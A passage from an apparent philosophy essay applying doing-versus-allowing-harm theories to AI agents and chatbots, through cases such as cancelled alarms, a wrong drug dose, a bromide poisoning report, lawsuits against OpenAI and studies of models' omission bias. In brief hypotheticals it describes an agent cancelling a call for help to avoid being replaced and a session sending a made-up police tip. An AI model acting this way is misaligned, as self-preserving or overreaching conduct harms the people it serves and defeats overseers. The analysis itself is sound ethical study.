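| Hall | Denied a resource to which the victim had a right | Denied a resource; the right depends on the contract and the law | Denied a resource; the right was probably the firm's |
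| Kamm | Killed | Let die | Let die |

The accounts disagree most about Employer's System. If the employment contract promises a working alarm, the man has a claim to it that doesn't rest on need, so on Woollard's account the agent did the harm. Kamm thinks that someone with a duty to save a life who starts to help and then stops has wrongly let the person die. She suggests that denying a person aid, even aid he has a contractual right to, wrongs him less, or at least differently, than taking a life he could have had without that aid. So the contract changes how Woollard's account classifies the case, but on Kamm's the agent still allowed the harm.

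In Free Service, the firm seems to do something like cancelling a charitable payment, but it matters what the user gave up to rely on the service. Kamm discusses people who put themselves in danger because someone has promised to help them. If the help doesn't come, she thinks the wrong is closer to killing, because relying on the promise has come close to making them lose something they had independently. The firm would be in this position if it had advertised its app as a replacement for a personal alarm and the man had left his own at home. Even if the firm merely allowed his death, that does little to excuse it. In her paper on driverless cars, Woollard says that our permission to withhold our other resources is much weaker than our permission to withhold the use of our bodies, and depends more on a society's conventions about ownership.

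As in Shock, removing the safeguard could also create a new cause of death. Suppose that cancelling the alert also set the room to "all clear", which switched off its emergency ventilation, and the man died sooner from the lack of ventilation. The agent would then have killed him in all three versions. But in the last two, where he depended on the agent's side for help, Kamm would give the killing practically the same moral weight as letting him die.

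### Owning, having access and being authorised

An AI agent normally owns nothing. It runs on someone else's computers, reads someone else's files and uses borrowed passwords or digital keys. We need to separate three things that are easy to confuse when reading a log.

An agent has access to a resource if its commands to that resource will work. The agent is authorised to use the resource if someone entitled to decide has permitted that use. The resource belongs to the agent, in Woollard's sense, only if the agent has a privileged say over it. The session that sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police had access to the form, which accepted submissions from anyone. It was less clear whether the session was authorised, because Anthropic had not forbidden it to submit forms, but the police had presumably not invited made-up evidence. The tip records belonged to neither the session nor Anthropic.

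A borrowed car counts as Bob's because he may use it for his own purposes. Woollard describes belonging as the authority to decide what happens to a thing on the basis of one's own interests and desires. Borrowed credentials don't count as the agent's in this sense, because the agent is more like a chauffeur, who has the keys but is supposed to drive where his employer wants. Taking the car out without permission doesn't make it the chauffeur's.

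If we treat the session as the agent and ignore the people it works for, it has no resources of its own to withdraw. Suppose a session in a hospital writes and starts a script that monitors a patient's breathing and calls a nurse if the breathing stops. Later the session shuts down the script, and the patient dies. On Kamm's account, the session seems to have let the patient die, because it ended help it was itself providing. On Woollard's, it did the harm, because the script was running on the hospital's computer and the hospital meant it to protect the patient.

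A log is good evidence that the agent had access, since it shows that a command worked. It may also contain the instructions that gave the agent its authority. But someone has to read contracts, terms of service and perhaps the law to find out who owned the alarm, or whether the staff had a claim to it.

### Acting for the owner

The verdicts on Employer's System and Free Service depend on the assumption that an agent can inherit the standing of the people it works for. This is plausible for human beings. For example, it seems not to matter whether the firefighter or a colleague moves the net, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that McMahan explains this by allowing people to act as a team. Kamm makes a similar point about a hospital in which one employee connects a patient to a machine and another disconnects her on the hospital's orders. Kamm treats the second employee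 as part of the entity that gave the aid, so the patient's death is a case of letting die.

An agent that follows its employer's rule about false alarms fits this description well without owning anything itself, because the employer owns the alarm and the agent carries out the employer's decision. An agent that cancels the call to avoid being replaced is more like an intruder who has found the keys. On Woollard's account, this agent did the harm in all three versions, because even the free alerts belonged to a third party that had authorised them to protect the user. Kamm would say that the agent killed the user, and Hanser would say that it did something worse than allowing his death.

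Honest mistakes are harder to classify. Suppose the instruction was only "cancel false alarms", and the agent wrongly judged a real alarm to be false. If its role of deciding which calls to cancel defines its authority, it acted for the employer. If the words of the instruction define its authority, it had no authority to cancel a real alarm, so it acted on its own. We can't tell from McMahan's remark about teams which description to use. The first seems better to me, because we normally say that a hospital has made a mistake when a nurse, doing her job, disconnects the wrong patient, though an owner who wants to disown the agent will prefer the second.

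Permission to end aid is also not enough to make ending it a case of letting die. Kamm considers someone who has a right to end life-saving aid but had no part in providing it. She thinks he kills, though permissibly, if he ends the aid. A telephone company might have legal power to block nuisance calls and use an agent to do it. If the agent blocks the call from the man's own alarm, the company's legal power may justify the block, but doesn't make it a case of letting die.

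Sometimes an agent works for several parties at once. A technology firm may run the model, a landlord may pay for it, and a tenant may give it instructions. In Own Device, each of them might own part of the equipment. If the agent sends a cancel command to the tenant's device, it interferes with his property. If it stops the firm's server from passing on his call, on the firm's instructions, the firm is arguably just refusing the use of its own server. The log can help distinguish these cases, because it may show where the cancellation took effect.

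### Whether the account is circular

The distinction between doing and allowing harm is meant to help explain why some conduct is harder to justify. If drawing the distinction requires knowing what belongs to whom, and belonging is a moral notion, the explanation may be circular.

On Woollard's account, ownership helps to determine whether someone does harm or merely allows it, but it doesn't settle whether they act rightly. The account therefore avoids the simple mistake of defining "doing harm" as "wrongly causing harm". Someone who takes Victor's car to drive a busload of injured children to hospital may do harm to Victor and be justified. The caller in Impoverished Village might cancel his payment out of spite, which would be bad behaviour even though he merely allows harm.

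A more serious version of the charge starts from Woollard's view that something belongs to a person only if other people are forbidden to interfere with it, at least without a good reason. So when we say that Bob did harm because he moved Victor's car, we have already assumed a moral rule against moving it. Woollard accepts that the distinction depends on moral facts and thinks it should. In her view, it is fundamentally a distinction between behaviour that intrudes on other people and behaviour that doesn't, and we can't tell whether moving a car intrudes on Victor unless we know whether the car is his.

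A critic could ask why we need a notion of belonging that already treats doing and allowing differently. Woollard answers by imagining a relation that treats them alike, which she calls belonging*. If my body belonged* to me, and this made it wrong for others to harm it, it would be equally wrong for them to allow harm to it. They would have to use their own bodies to protect mine whenever I needed it, and I would have to do the same for them, so none of us would be free to use our bodies as we wished. She concludes that a body can be fully someone's own only if others may not harm it but may sometimes refuse to protect it.

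This seems to me a good reply about bodies. We also don't need to know who owned the boulder to see that Bob did harm by pushing it at Victor. The reply is less convincing about safeguards. Bob's two drives differ only in whose car he took. If someone asks why taking Victor's car is harder to justify, the answer "because that would be doing harm" adds nothing to "because it is Victor's". Hall's approach has an advantage here because it directly addresses who had a right to the car.

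Kamm tries to keep morality out of the classification. She calls dependence a causal notion and points out that letting someone die can be wrong while killing can be permissible, so we can't be choosing the word just by judging the act. McMahan likewise set out to find "empirical criteria" for the two concepts. But Impoverished Village makes it difficult to leave ownership out. If we look only at causes, the accountant was about to help the villagers and the caller stopped him, as an intruder would. We can say that the villagers depended on the caller's help only if we say that the money belonged to the caller.

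### When nobody has settled the rights

Woollard considers it a virtue of her account that it works with different theories of what belongs to whom, and she says that disputes about classification are often disputes about belonging. This helps if a contract or a law can settle who has a claim to what. In Deleted Records, the clinic had set aside an appointment for the patient, and she had a claim to it because she had booked it. The missing appointment is therefore part of the sequence that harmed her, and we don't have to ask how surprising its absence was. Even the doubtful link, that she did not come to the clinic, is a fact about her own body, which belongs to her if anything does.

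Shared services can fall outside the rules. Suppose the man's personal alarm has connected itself to a café's open wireless network, and an agent that manages the network disconnects it to free capacity. In her 2013 article, Woollard counts a third party's resource as the victim's if the provider intends the victim to use it, and as the agent's if the victim is neither using it nor meant to use it. If the café never meant its network to carry alarms, neither rule applies, because the man was using the network without being meant to. On the conditions that Blair reports from Woollard's book, the agent merely allowed the harm unless the man had some claim to the connection. He might have a claim if the café had a sign offering free wireless to customers and he had bought a coffee.

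Data raise a different problem because several people can hold and use copies of the same record. Woollard takes part of her idea of belonging from the legal philosopher A. M. Honoré, who describes a right to exclusive physical control of a thing. That right suits a car, which only one person can drive at a time, better than it suits a record. Suppose a hiker's phone sends her position to a mapping company before it breaks. She lies injured in a valley, and rescuers are about to ask the company where she is. An agent clearing old files for the company deletes the last copy, and she dies. The hiker could say the record of her movements was hers, while the company could say it had merely stopped storing something for her. The law might let her see the record or have it erased without obliging anyone to keep it.

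Woollard's account gives no single verdict on the agent until somebody settles who had the right to that record. On Kamm's account, the agent let the hiker die if it was acting for the company, because she lost only what she would have had through the company's storage. Hall would say that the agent denied her a resource, and would still have to ask whether she had a right to it. If a new law required mapping companies to keep such records for rescuers, the hiker would have a claim that did not rest on her need. An agent that deleted the file would then have done the harm on Woollard's account, but Kamm would still say that it let her die.

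## Classifying text that a person acts on

The command that deletes the hiker's file takes effect without a decision by anyone else, but the number in Wrong Dose harms nobody until a person reads it, believes it and swallows the tablets. On some accounts that person's decision makes no difference, while on others it can break the connection between the chatbot and the illness.

### When another person's act breaks the chain

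Lawyers call an act that breaks the causal link between an earlier act and its result a *novus actus interveniens* (new intervening act). In the best-known version of the rule, from the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, a second person's "free, deliberate, and informed" act normally relieves the first person of responsibility for what follows, unless the two are acting together. In 2007 the House of Lords considered when someone who supplies an illegal drug is guilty of manslaughter if the buyer chooses to take it and dies. Its answer was "never" if the buyer was "a fully-informed and responsible adult", according to Inner Temple Library's *Daily Telegraph Law Reports, 18th October 2007* (2007).

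*Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), an article on causation in criminal law, quotes the lawyer Glanville Williams on the exceptions to this rule. The second person breaks the chain of causation only if he is old enough to be responsible, is of sound mind, fully knows what he is doing, and is not under pressure that the first person created. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* uses the term "innocent agents" for people who have been hypnotised, drugged or deceived into causing harm. The law treats that harm as the direct work of whoever did this to them. The victim in Poisoner lifts the cup himself, but he doesn't break the chain because he thinks it contains only tea.

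The rule rests on the idea that if I control an act by my own will, the act can't also be yours. The philosopher Joel Feinberg rejected this because people often cause one another's voluntary acts. He proposed that the more predictable the second person's behaviour is, voluntary or not, the less likely it is to break the causal connection.

*Novus Actus and Beyond* defends Feinberg's approach with an English murder case. A man secretly drugged his victim for months to make him doubt his own sanity, then one evening encouraged him to drink large amounts of whisky. The whisky and a sedative together killed him. The judge told the jury that the victim's decision to drink was informed only if he knew that the other man meant the whisky to kill him. But the victim knew what he was drinking. Feinberg's approach explains the conviction better, since the months of manipulation had made the drinking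 much more likely. By contrast, Summers argues in *Commonsense Causation in the Law* that psychology experiments support Hart and Honoré's emphasis on choice.

Feinberg's test is a matter of degree, so it will often fail to give a definite answer, but it seems to point in the right direction for chatbots. The more readily people follow medical advice from software, the less their decisions separate the software from the result. The encyclopedia entry on causation similarly suggests that someone bears more of the risk for what he gives others a reason to do than for what he gives them an opportunity to do. A shopping site that lists a drug gives its customers an opportunity to take it, while a chatbot that recommends a dose gives its users a reason to take it.

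### Intervening agents in the philosophers' accounts

Woollard is the philosopher closest to the lawyers, because she asks whether the sequence leading to the harm ran through another person's independent will. It did not in the case of the servant who carried the poisoned food. Neither Bennett nor Quinn has such a rule. Quinn compares only the agent's own contributions with one another.

If the chain breaks, what the first person did is hard to classify. A drug dealer could have prevented his customer's death by keeping the drug, so if he didn't do the harm, he must have allowed it. But he handed over the drug, which is much more than failing to prevent a death. Barry and Øverland's third category, between doing and allowing, might suit him better.

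### Wrong Dose under four procedures

Suppose the correct dose is 5 mg. The person asks how much to take, the chatbot answers 50 mg, and she takes 50 mg because she believes the answer.

Donagan's counterfactual test is to imagine that the chatbot had produced nothing. She would then have read the leaflet in the box and taken 5 mg, so the chatbot did the harm. If the leaflet contained the same mistake, she would have fallen ill anyway, and the chatbot only allowed the harm. Her decision matters in this test only as an event that would or would not have happened.

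On Bennett's account, the chatbot did the harm if few of its possible replies would have led her to take 50 mg. But that number also depends on her. If she had already decided to take 50 mg and only an explicit warning would have stopped her, she would have become ill after nearly any reply, so a chatbot that confirmed the dose would merely have allowed the harm.

On Quinn's account, the chatbot did the harm because its most direct contribution was writing the wrong number. Swallowing the tablets was a closer cause of the illness, but the user did that. The chatbot still did the harm if she would have taken 50 mg anyway, as long as she actually took it because of the reply. If she ignored the number, the chatbot contributed only by not warning her, so it allowed the harm.

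To apply Woollard's account, we follow the chain from the reply to the illness. The chatbot wrote "50 mg", the person read and believed it, she swallowed the tablets, and the drug poisoned her. All these facts are positive. The chain runs through her action, but she meant to take a normal dose, so she is like the servant with the poisoned food, and the chatbot did the harm.

### Changing the text and the reader

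A true text can be dangerous because of what it leaves out. Suppose the chatbot writes, correctly, that hospitals give up to 50 mg of the drug, but doesn't mention that they do so only while a machine monitors the patient's breathing. The person takes 50 mg at home, having been misled as badly as before.

This change makes Quinn's account somewhat harder to apply, because the chatbot contributed both by writing the sentence and by leaving out the warning, and neither explains the illness only by explaining the other. It seems best to treat the reply as one contribution, since she received it as a whole, in which case Quinn's account implies that the chatbot did the harm.

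Suppose the reply includes the warning, and she understands it but takes the risk because she wants a stronger effect. Or suppose she is a nurse who recognises 50 mg as an overdose, and the mistake gives her the idea of trying it. The table assumes that the harm would not have happened without the text and few other texts would have led to it.

| Variation | Donagan | Bennett | Quinn | Woollard | Hart and Honoré's chain |
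|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False dose, reader believes it | Did | Did | Did | Did | Unbroken |
| True but incomplete, reader doesn't know the risk | Did | Did | Did, if the reply is one contribution | Did | Unbroken |
| True with a full warning, reader knows the risk | Did | Did | Did | Allowed | Broken |
| False dose, reader knows it is too high | Did | Did | Did | Allowed | Broken |
| False dose, a program delivers it | Did | Did | Did | Did | Unbroken |
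| False dose, another AI agent acts on it | Did | Did | Did | Did, unless the second agent has an independent will and knows the risk | Unbroken, unless the second agent counts as an informed person |

Whether the text is true makes little difference by itself. The reader's knowledge changes the verdict on Woollard's account and breaks the causal chain on Hart and Honoré's, but it changes nothing on the other three accounts. Their result is hard to accept in the case of the full warning, because a pharmacist who answers a question accurately and explains the danger has not poisoned a customer who then takes too much.

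Quinn could reply that the pharmacist did the harm but, because of the customer's choice, wronged nobody. He bases the right not to be harmed on a person's say over her own body, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on doing and allowing points out that such a right must make an exception for people who wish to be harmed. This reply works less well for someone who accepts a risk and hopes to escape it, because she doesn't wish to be ill.

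Woollard and the lawyers face a different difficulty, because knowledge comes in degrees. The person may know that 50 mg is a lot without knowing that it can stop her breathing. She may also have scrolled past the warning. The conversation log shows that the warning was on her screen, but not whether she read or understood it.

### Text that a program runs

If software sends the chatbot's "50 mg" straight to a drug pump, no reader's decision comes between the text and the harm. The law treats an intervening mechanism very differently from an intervening person. According to the encyclopedia entry on causation, someone who kills with a spring-gun, which fires when the victim trips a wire, kills directly. This is true even if the mechanism leaves something to chance, like a revolver with one bullet in six chambers. So an unreliable pump program would not break the causal chain either.

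The model may produce the same tokens whether a patient or a pump receives them, so we have to know what received them to classify them.

Some coding software falls in between, because it shows each command to a person and waits for her approval. Suppose a developer approves the command in Deleted Records. The log records her click whether or not she understands what the command will do. If she thinks it will clear test data, her approval does not break the causal chain. If she sees that it will delete the clinic's appointments and approves it anyway, her act looks free, deliberate and informed, and under Hart and Honoré's rule such an act normally breaks the chain. But she and the agent are working on the same task, so they may count as acting together, which is an exception to the rule.

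A second AI agent might also read the text. Suppose the chatbot puts the wrong dose in a summary, and the second agent places a prescription order for 50 mg. If Keshet is right that a language model has no will of its own, the second agent is a complicated spring-gun. If he is wrong, whether the second agent breaks the chain depends on what it had read. An agent that had read only the summary resembles a deceived person. An agent that had also read the correct dose on the drug's label, and ordered 50 mg anyway, is a better candidate for breaking the chain. If we count the chatbot's session and the second agent's session as one agent, there is no intervening agent.

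### The man who replaced his salt

Real records can leave much of this unclear, as one published case shows. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He became more paranoid, had hallucinations and tried to escape, and doctors held him for psychiatric treatment. His blood contained 1,700 mg of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range. He recovered over three weeks in hospital.

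Once he had improved, the man explained that he had read about the harmful effects of table salt (sodium chloride). He could find advice only on cutting out sodium, so he decided to experiment with cutting out chloride. After consulting ChatGPT, where he said he had read that bromide can replace chloride, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months. Eichenberger and colleagues think the answer was probably about other uses, such as cleaning.

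The report establishes the poisoning very well, but it relies on the patient's memory for the chatbot's part in it. Eichenberger and colleagues had no log of the conversation and could only infer from the dates that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. When they asked version 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide. The answer noted that context matters, but it included no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. The man could have received a similar answer, but this test doesn't show that he did. The answer he received would have depended on what he had typed before, and it might have contained a warning.

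Suppose he asked a general question about chemistry, and the chatbot gave a true but incomplete answer that listed bromide. He had studied nutrition at college and knew he was experimenting on himself, but he apparently didn't know that bromide was poisonous, so for Hart and Honoré his decision was not informed and did not break the causal chain. Feinberg's test suggests the opposite, since hardly anyone who reads that one chemical can replace another goes on to eat it for three months. If he had asked what to put on his food, his reaction would have been much more expectable, and both tests would connect the chatbot to the poisoning. If the reply had clearly warned him, he would have been an informed reader, and Woollard would say that the chatbot merely allowed the harm. Donagan's test depends on whether he would have found bromide somewhere else, which we could not learn even from a complete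 log.

When a reporter asked OpenAI about the case, a spokesperson pointed to the company's terms, which state that its services are not meant for diagnosing or treating any health condition (Live Science, *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*). OpenAI also said in 2025 that it was training its products to prompt users to seek professional advice (Live Science, *Man who consulted ChatGPT about cutting out table salt ended up hospitalized*). The terms may matter legally, but they can hardly make a reader informed in Hart and Honoré's sense, because someone who knows that a chatbot can be wrong about health still doesn't know that sodium bromide will make him psychotic.

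### "Encouraging" and "failing" in the suits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in separate state courts. The states coordinated the suits and use the same lawyers, and the complaints contain long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

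The eight states' complaints against OpenAI use verbs of both doing and allowing. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Iowa's suit accuses ChatGPT of "encouraging paranoia" and coaching people to hurt others or kill themselves. The complaints also allege that the chatbot helped with suicide and violence *or* failed to discourage them. *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (Xinhua, 2026) reports a further charge that the company failed to adequately disclose known risks.

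If a user had already made up his mind and the chatbot only answered neutrally, without discouraging him, then on most of the accounts it allowed the death. If its replies strengthened his resolve, they helped to cause the death, and Quinn would say that the chatbot did the harm. A long conversation can contain both kinds of reply. The states don't have to decide whether the chatbot did or allowed the harm, especially as they are suing under consumer protection laws and also accuse OpenAI of making misleading public statements about the product's safety.

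The complaints may also use different verbs for the company and the chatbot. Florida sued in June, and Daily Sabah's *Florida sues OpenAI in first state-level case against ChatGPT* summarises its complaint as accusing OpenAI of "allowing ChatGPT to assist mass shooters", so the chatbot assists and the company allows it. A private suit over a user's death in 2025, quoted by CBS News, alleges that design choices left him "manipulated, deceived and encouraged to suicide". A choice based on deception is not considered free and informed, so if the allegation is true, his own decision may not break the causal chain between the design choices and his death.

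OpenAI replied to the eight states that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" into ChatGPT, including parental controls and break reminders. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reproduces the statement, in which the company adds that no system can be perfect and that it wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry. This mainly answers the charge that it failed to protect people. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had responded to earlier complaints with a more direct denial, saying that its models had repeatedly encouraged the individuals concerned to seek real-world support. If so, the chatbot made some attempt to discourage them, but it could still have encouraged them at other points in the same conversations.

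### Novels, games and chatbots

Philosophers have also asked who is responsible when a conversation with a chatbot ends in harm. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (Voinea, Register and colleagues, 2026) treats talking to a chatbot as engaging with a fictional character. Its title alludes to Goethe's novel about a young man who kills himself, which people in the eighteenth century blamed for real suicides.

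They compare chatbots with novels and video games in four respects: how much control the creators have over the content and the user's experience, what the fictional world is like, what kind of engagement it invites, and how the experience is structured. They conclude that AI companies are morally responsible when chatbot use leads to harm, because the companies keep some control over a chatbot after releasing it and can monitor how people use it. This responsibility doesn't require perfect control over the chatbot's outputs. A novelist can't observe a reader's reactions and change the rest of the story in response.

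On this argument, a company that could have seen a dangerous conversation and stepped in may be responsible for letting it continue, whether the chatbot did the harm or allowed it. The law reaches a similar result on different grounds when it holds employers liable for their employees' wrongs, whether or not the employers caused them. Stanford HAI's *When Artificial Agents Lie, Defame, and Defraud, Who Is to Blame?* (2021) suggested that rule as a precedent for harm done by an artificial agent's words.

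The comparison with fiction fits a companion chatbot better than it fits Wrong Dose. Someone who asks how many tablets to take acts on the reply because she takes it for a fact, not because she is playing along with a character. The argument from control still applies to her case, since the company could test its chatbot's answers about common drugs and correct them after release. Monitoring would help her less, because her question looks like thousands of others and the company would have to notice the wrong number before she took the tablets.

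## Checking a verdict against the judgments of people and language models

The pharmacist example counts against some of the accounts because few people would say that someone who gives a clear warning has harmed a customer who ignores it. Philosophers test accounts of doing and allowing harm mainly by comparing each account's verdicts with what it seems natural to say. This method works only if what seems natural depends on how the agent was related to the harm, not on whether people approve of the agent.

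### Blame affects the choice of words

In two experiments, Cushman, Knobe and Sinnott-Armstrong (2008, *Moral appraisals affect doing/allowing judgments*) found that people are more likely to describe behaviour as "doing" when they think it morally bad.

A blog post, *Active versus passive attributions based on perceived morality* (2011), describes vignettes in which an emergency doctor disconnects a man from a machine. In one version, the doctor thinks the poor man deserves to die with dignity. In the other, he thinks "the bum deserves to die" and wants to save resources for other people. Readers of the second version were more likely to say that he "ended the patient's life" than that he "allowed" it to end, although he disconnected the man in both versions.

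Those readers might have been responding to the doctor's reasons rather than to their own disapproval. Another vignette makes this less likely, because everyone read the same story. A pregnant woman learns that her foetus lacks vitamin B6 and will die unless she changes her diet. People with stronger pro-life opinions were more likely to say that she made the foetus die. They were also more likely to say that she made her vitamin level fall, although whether she did seems to be an empirical question.

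David Rodríguez-Arias and colleagues found a similar effect among people who make such decisions for a living. They gave end-of-life stories to 122 laypeople and 184 medical students and professionals for *How do people use ‘killing’, ‘letting die’ and related bioethical concepts?* (2020). According to *What counts as killing and what as letting die?*, a post about the research, participants chose whether the doctor ended the patient's life or allowed it to end, and whether the doctor or the illness caused the death. They also chose whether the doctor killed the patient, let the patient die or enabled the death.

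People's answers depended on what the patient wanted. If she wished to die, they treated her illness as the cause of death and said the doctor had allowed her life to end. If she did not, they treated the doctor's behaviour as the cause. But on Quinn's account, a doctor who switches off a respirator does the harm whatever the patient wants.

In *Person as Scientist, Person as Moralist*, Knobe argues that effects like these are not mistakes. In his best-known example, the chairman of a company approves a new programme to make money and says he doesn't care what it does to the environment. If the programme harms the environment, most people say that he harmed it intentionally, but if it helps, most say that he helped it unintentionally. Other researchers have found the same pattern among Hindi speakers and four-year-olds. Knobe concludes that moral considerations are part of people's basic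 grasp of such concepts. If he is right about doing and allowing too, Bennett's morally neutral distinction replaces the ordinary one instead of analysing it. Bennett might accept this, since he already thought that ordinary speech mixed in questions of responsibility, such as whose job it was to water the plants.

*Unifying morality's influence on non-moral judgments* proposes that several of these effects arise because moral judgments change which alternatives people regard as relevant. A reader who thinks the doctor should have left the machine on will readily picture the patient still connected and compare what happened with that, in effect choosing a baseline without noticing.

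Judgments about causation also influence moral judgments. Cushman and Young (2011) found that the difference between actions and omissions affects moral judgment mainly by affecting what people regard as the cause. Someone reading a log could therefore reason in a circle, saying that the agent "did" the harm because its conduct looks bad, and then judging the conduct worse because the agent did the harm.

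Blame can't be the whole explanation, though. In *Intention, temporal order, and moral judgments*, Sinnott-Armstrong, Mallon and colleagues (2008) found that an agent's intentions changed whether people judged an act wrong, but it was the order in which the act's good and bad effects occurred that changed whether they classified it as a killing. So people can disapprove of an act more without being more likely to call it a killing.

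### The cart, the rock and the third category

The most useful experiments for Cancelled Alert come from *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm* (Barry, Lindauer and Øverland, 2014), which varied whether the agent removed a barrier separately from whether he was culpable. In every story, a cart rolls down a hill and injures Tom. John either pushes the cart, fails to put a rock in its way, takes away a rock that would have stopped it, or puts down a rock that stops Tom from escaping. In the culpable versions, John knows that Tom will be hurt and could avoid it without giving anything up. In the innocent versions, he doesn't know and couldn't be expected to.

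Each of the three experiments had 240 online participants from the United States. Each participant read one story, so there were 30 answers per story. In the first experiment, participants chose between "doing harm" and "allowing harm". In the second, they could also choose "enabling harm". In the third, they rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that John should compensate Tom.

| What John did | "Doing", with two options | "Doing" / "allowing" / "enabling", with three options | Should compensate (mean) |
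|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed the cart, culpable | 83% | 80% / 7% / 13% | 6.17 |
| Pushed the cart, innocent | 57% | 33% / 13% / 53% | 4.87 |
| Removed the rock, culpable | 63% | 33% / 30% / 37% | 5.87 |
| Removed the rock, innocent | 20% | 13% / 23% / 63% | 2.50 |
| Blocked Tom's escape, culpable | 60% | 33% / 13% / 53% | 6.00 |
| Blocked Tom's escape, innocent | 40% | 7% / 17% / 77% | 2.60 |
| Failed to stop the cart, culpable | 10% | 3% / 77% / 20% | 4.27 |
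| Failed to stop the cart, innocent | 7% | 3% / 80% / 17% | 2.63 |

Barry and colleagues conclude that people treat removing a barrier as a category of its own. When participants had only two options, their answers about removing the rock fell between those about pushing the cart and those about standing by. When "enabling" was also an option, it was the most common answer. The compensation ratings don't match either of the other categories. Participants thought a culpable John owed about as much for removing the rock as for pushing the cart, but that an innocent John owed about as little as for failing to stop it.

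The evidence for a separate category is weaker than this suggests. An in-between result could mean that people see something in between, or that some see doing and others see allowing. When John knowingly removed the rock, the 30 participants split 10, 9 and 11 across the three options, which looks more like disagreement than a shared third category. This is also the version closest to an agent that knowingly cancels a real call for help. More than half of those who read about an innocent push called it "enabling", although that story contains no barrier. They may have used the word partly to say that John meant no harm.

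The fall from 63% to 20% fits Rickless's view that removing a safeguard is always allowing harm and that malice makes it look like doing. But innocence also made people less likely to say "doing" when John pushed the cart. That drop was smaller, but the difference between the two effects was not significant. The innocent John also did not know about Tom, whereas Rickless's passer-by knows exactly what he is doing when he moves a net to catch five other people. Barry and colleagues accept that what John could foresee, rather than blame for what he did, might explain their results. A fairer test of Rickless's view would let John know about Tom and give him a good reason to move the rock.

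The participants in these studies judged doctors, a pregnant woman and a man with a cart, so we don't know from the percentages how people would describe an alarm program that did the same thing.

### The same outcome in different words

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's disease problem raises a more general worry about intuitions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, a disease will kill 600 people unless someone acts. One group of participants was offered a choice between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600, with a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, and 72% chose the certain option. Another group was offered a choice between 400 people dying for certain and a one-third chance that nobody would die, with a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option, even though in both versions it leaves 200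 people alive and 400 dead.

Kahneman and Tversky explain this by saying that people mind a loss more than the absence of an equal gain, and that the wording determines which one they see. Critics of the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing suggest that the doctrine appeals to people for the same reason, and that killing may seem worse than letting die only because a killing looks like a loss and a failure to rescue looks like a missed gain. If so, a change of wording could reverse the judgment. "The agent deprived the man of rescue" sounds like a loss, while "the man went without a rescue" sounds like a missed gain.

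Kamm replies with a case in which everyone stands to lose. Poisonous snakes will soon overrun a town and kill anyone without protection. Someone is driving five healthy people to hospital for anti-venom, and the only way to arrive in time is to run over a healthy person who is blocking the road. All six are healthy now, so death would be a loss for each of them, yet it still seems wrong to kill the one to save the five. This is a good answer to the claim that the distinction is *only* a difference between losses and missed gains, but it doesn't show that wording has no effect on harder cases.

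Colombo allows for such an effect, arguing that intuitions may be generally trustworthy even if framing can change them in borderline cases. In later work, she treats the distinction as a useful rule of thumb for finding people who are especially responsible for a harm, but thinks it is less reliable when a case is unusual or its description leaves things out. Both conditions often apply to AI agents. In Cancelled Alert, for example, people have little experience of similar events, and we may not know whether the alarm software is part of the agent.

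People's moral judgments can also depend on whether they see the alternatives together. In *Principled moral sentiment and the flexibility of moral judgment and decision making*, participants judged policies that either harmed a resource to prevent greater harm or let the greater harm happen. When they judged a decision to do harm by itself, their approval depended partly on whether they endorsed moral rules against harming. When they judged both options together, the total harm affected their approval, but the difference between doing and allowing did not. The study measured how much weight people give to the distinction, not where they draw it. Still, whether a cancelled call seems worse to people than a withheld approval will probably depend on whether they read one case or both.

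### Language models that prefer to do nothing

Someone with thousands of logs may want a language model to classify them. Khursheed and colleagues used one to decide which runs of the server-room test counted as murder. But models have their own tendencies about action and inaction. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder (2025) gave language models 13 pairs of moral dilemmas and found that the models preferred inaction more strongly than people do.

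Lee and colleagues ran a larger test with 218 paired scenarios. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, which lies in the road in pain. In the first version, a friend who knows how to kill it humanely is waiting for the driver's word, and the model must answer yes or no to "Will you have your friend euthanize the deer?" In the second version, the friend will kill the deer unless the driver objects, and the question is whether to stop him. The possible outcomes are the same, but the default differs, so answering "no" leaves the deer in pain in the first version and lets the friend kill it in the second.

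A model that answers "no" both times therefore doesn't consistently favour either outcome. Lee and colleagues call answering "no" both times omission bias and answering "yes" both times action bias. A model that answers "yes" once and "no" once favours the same outcome under both defaults.

| Model | "No" both times | "Yes" both times | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
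| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2% | 2.3% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 22.0% | 1.8% | 76.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |
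| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |

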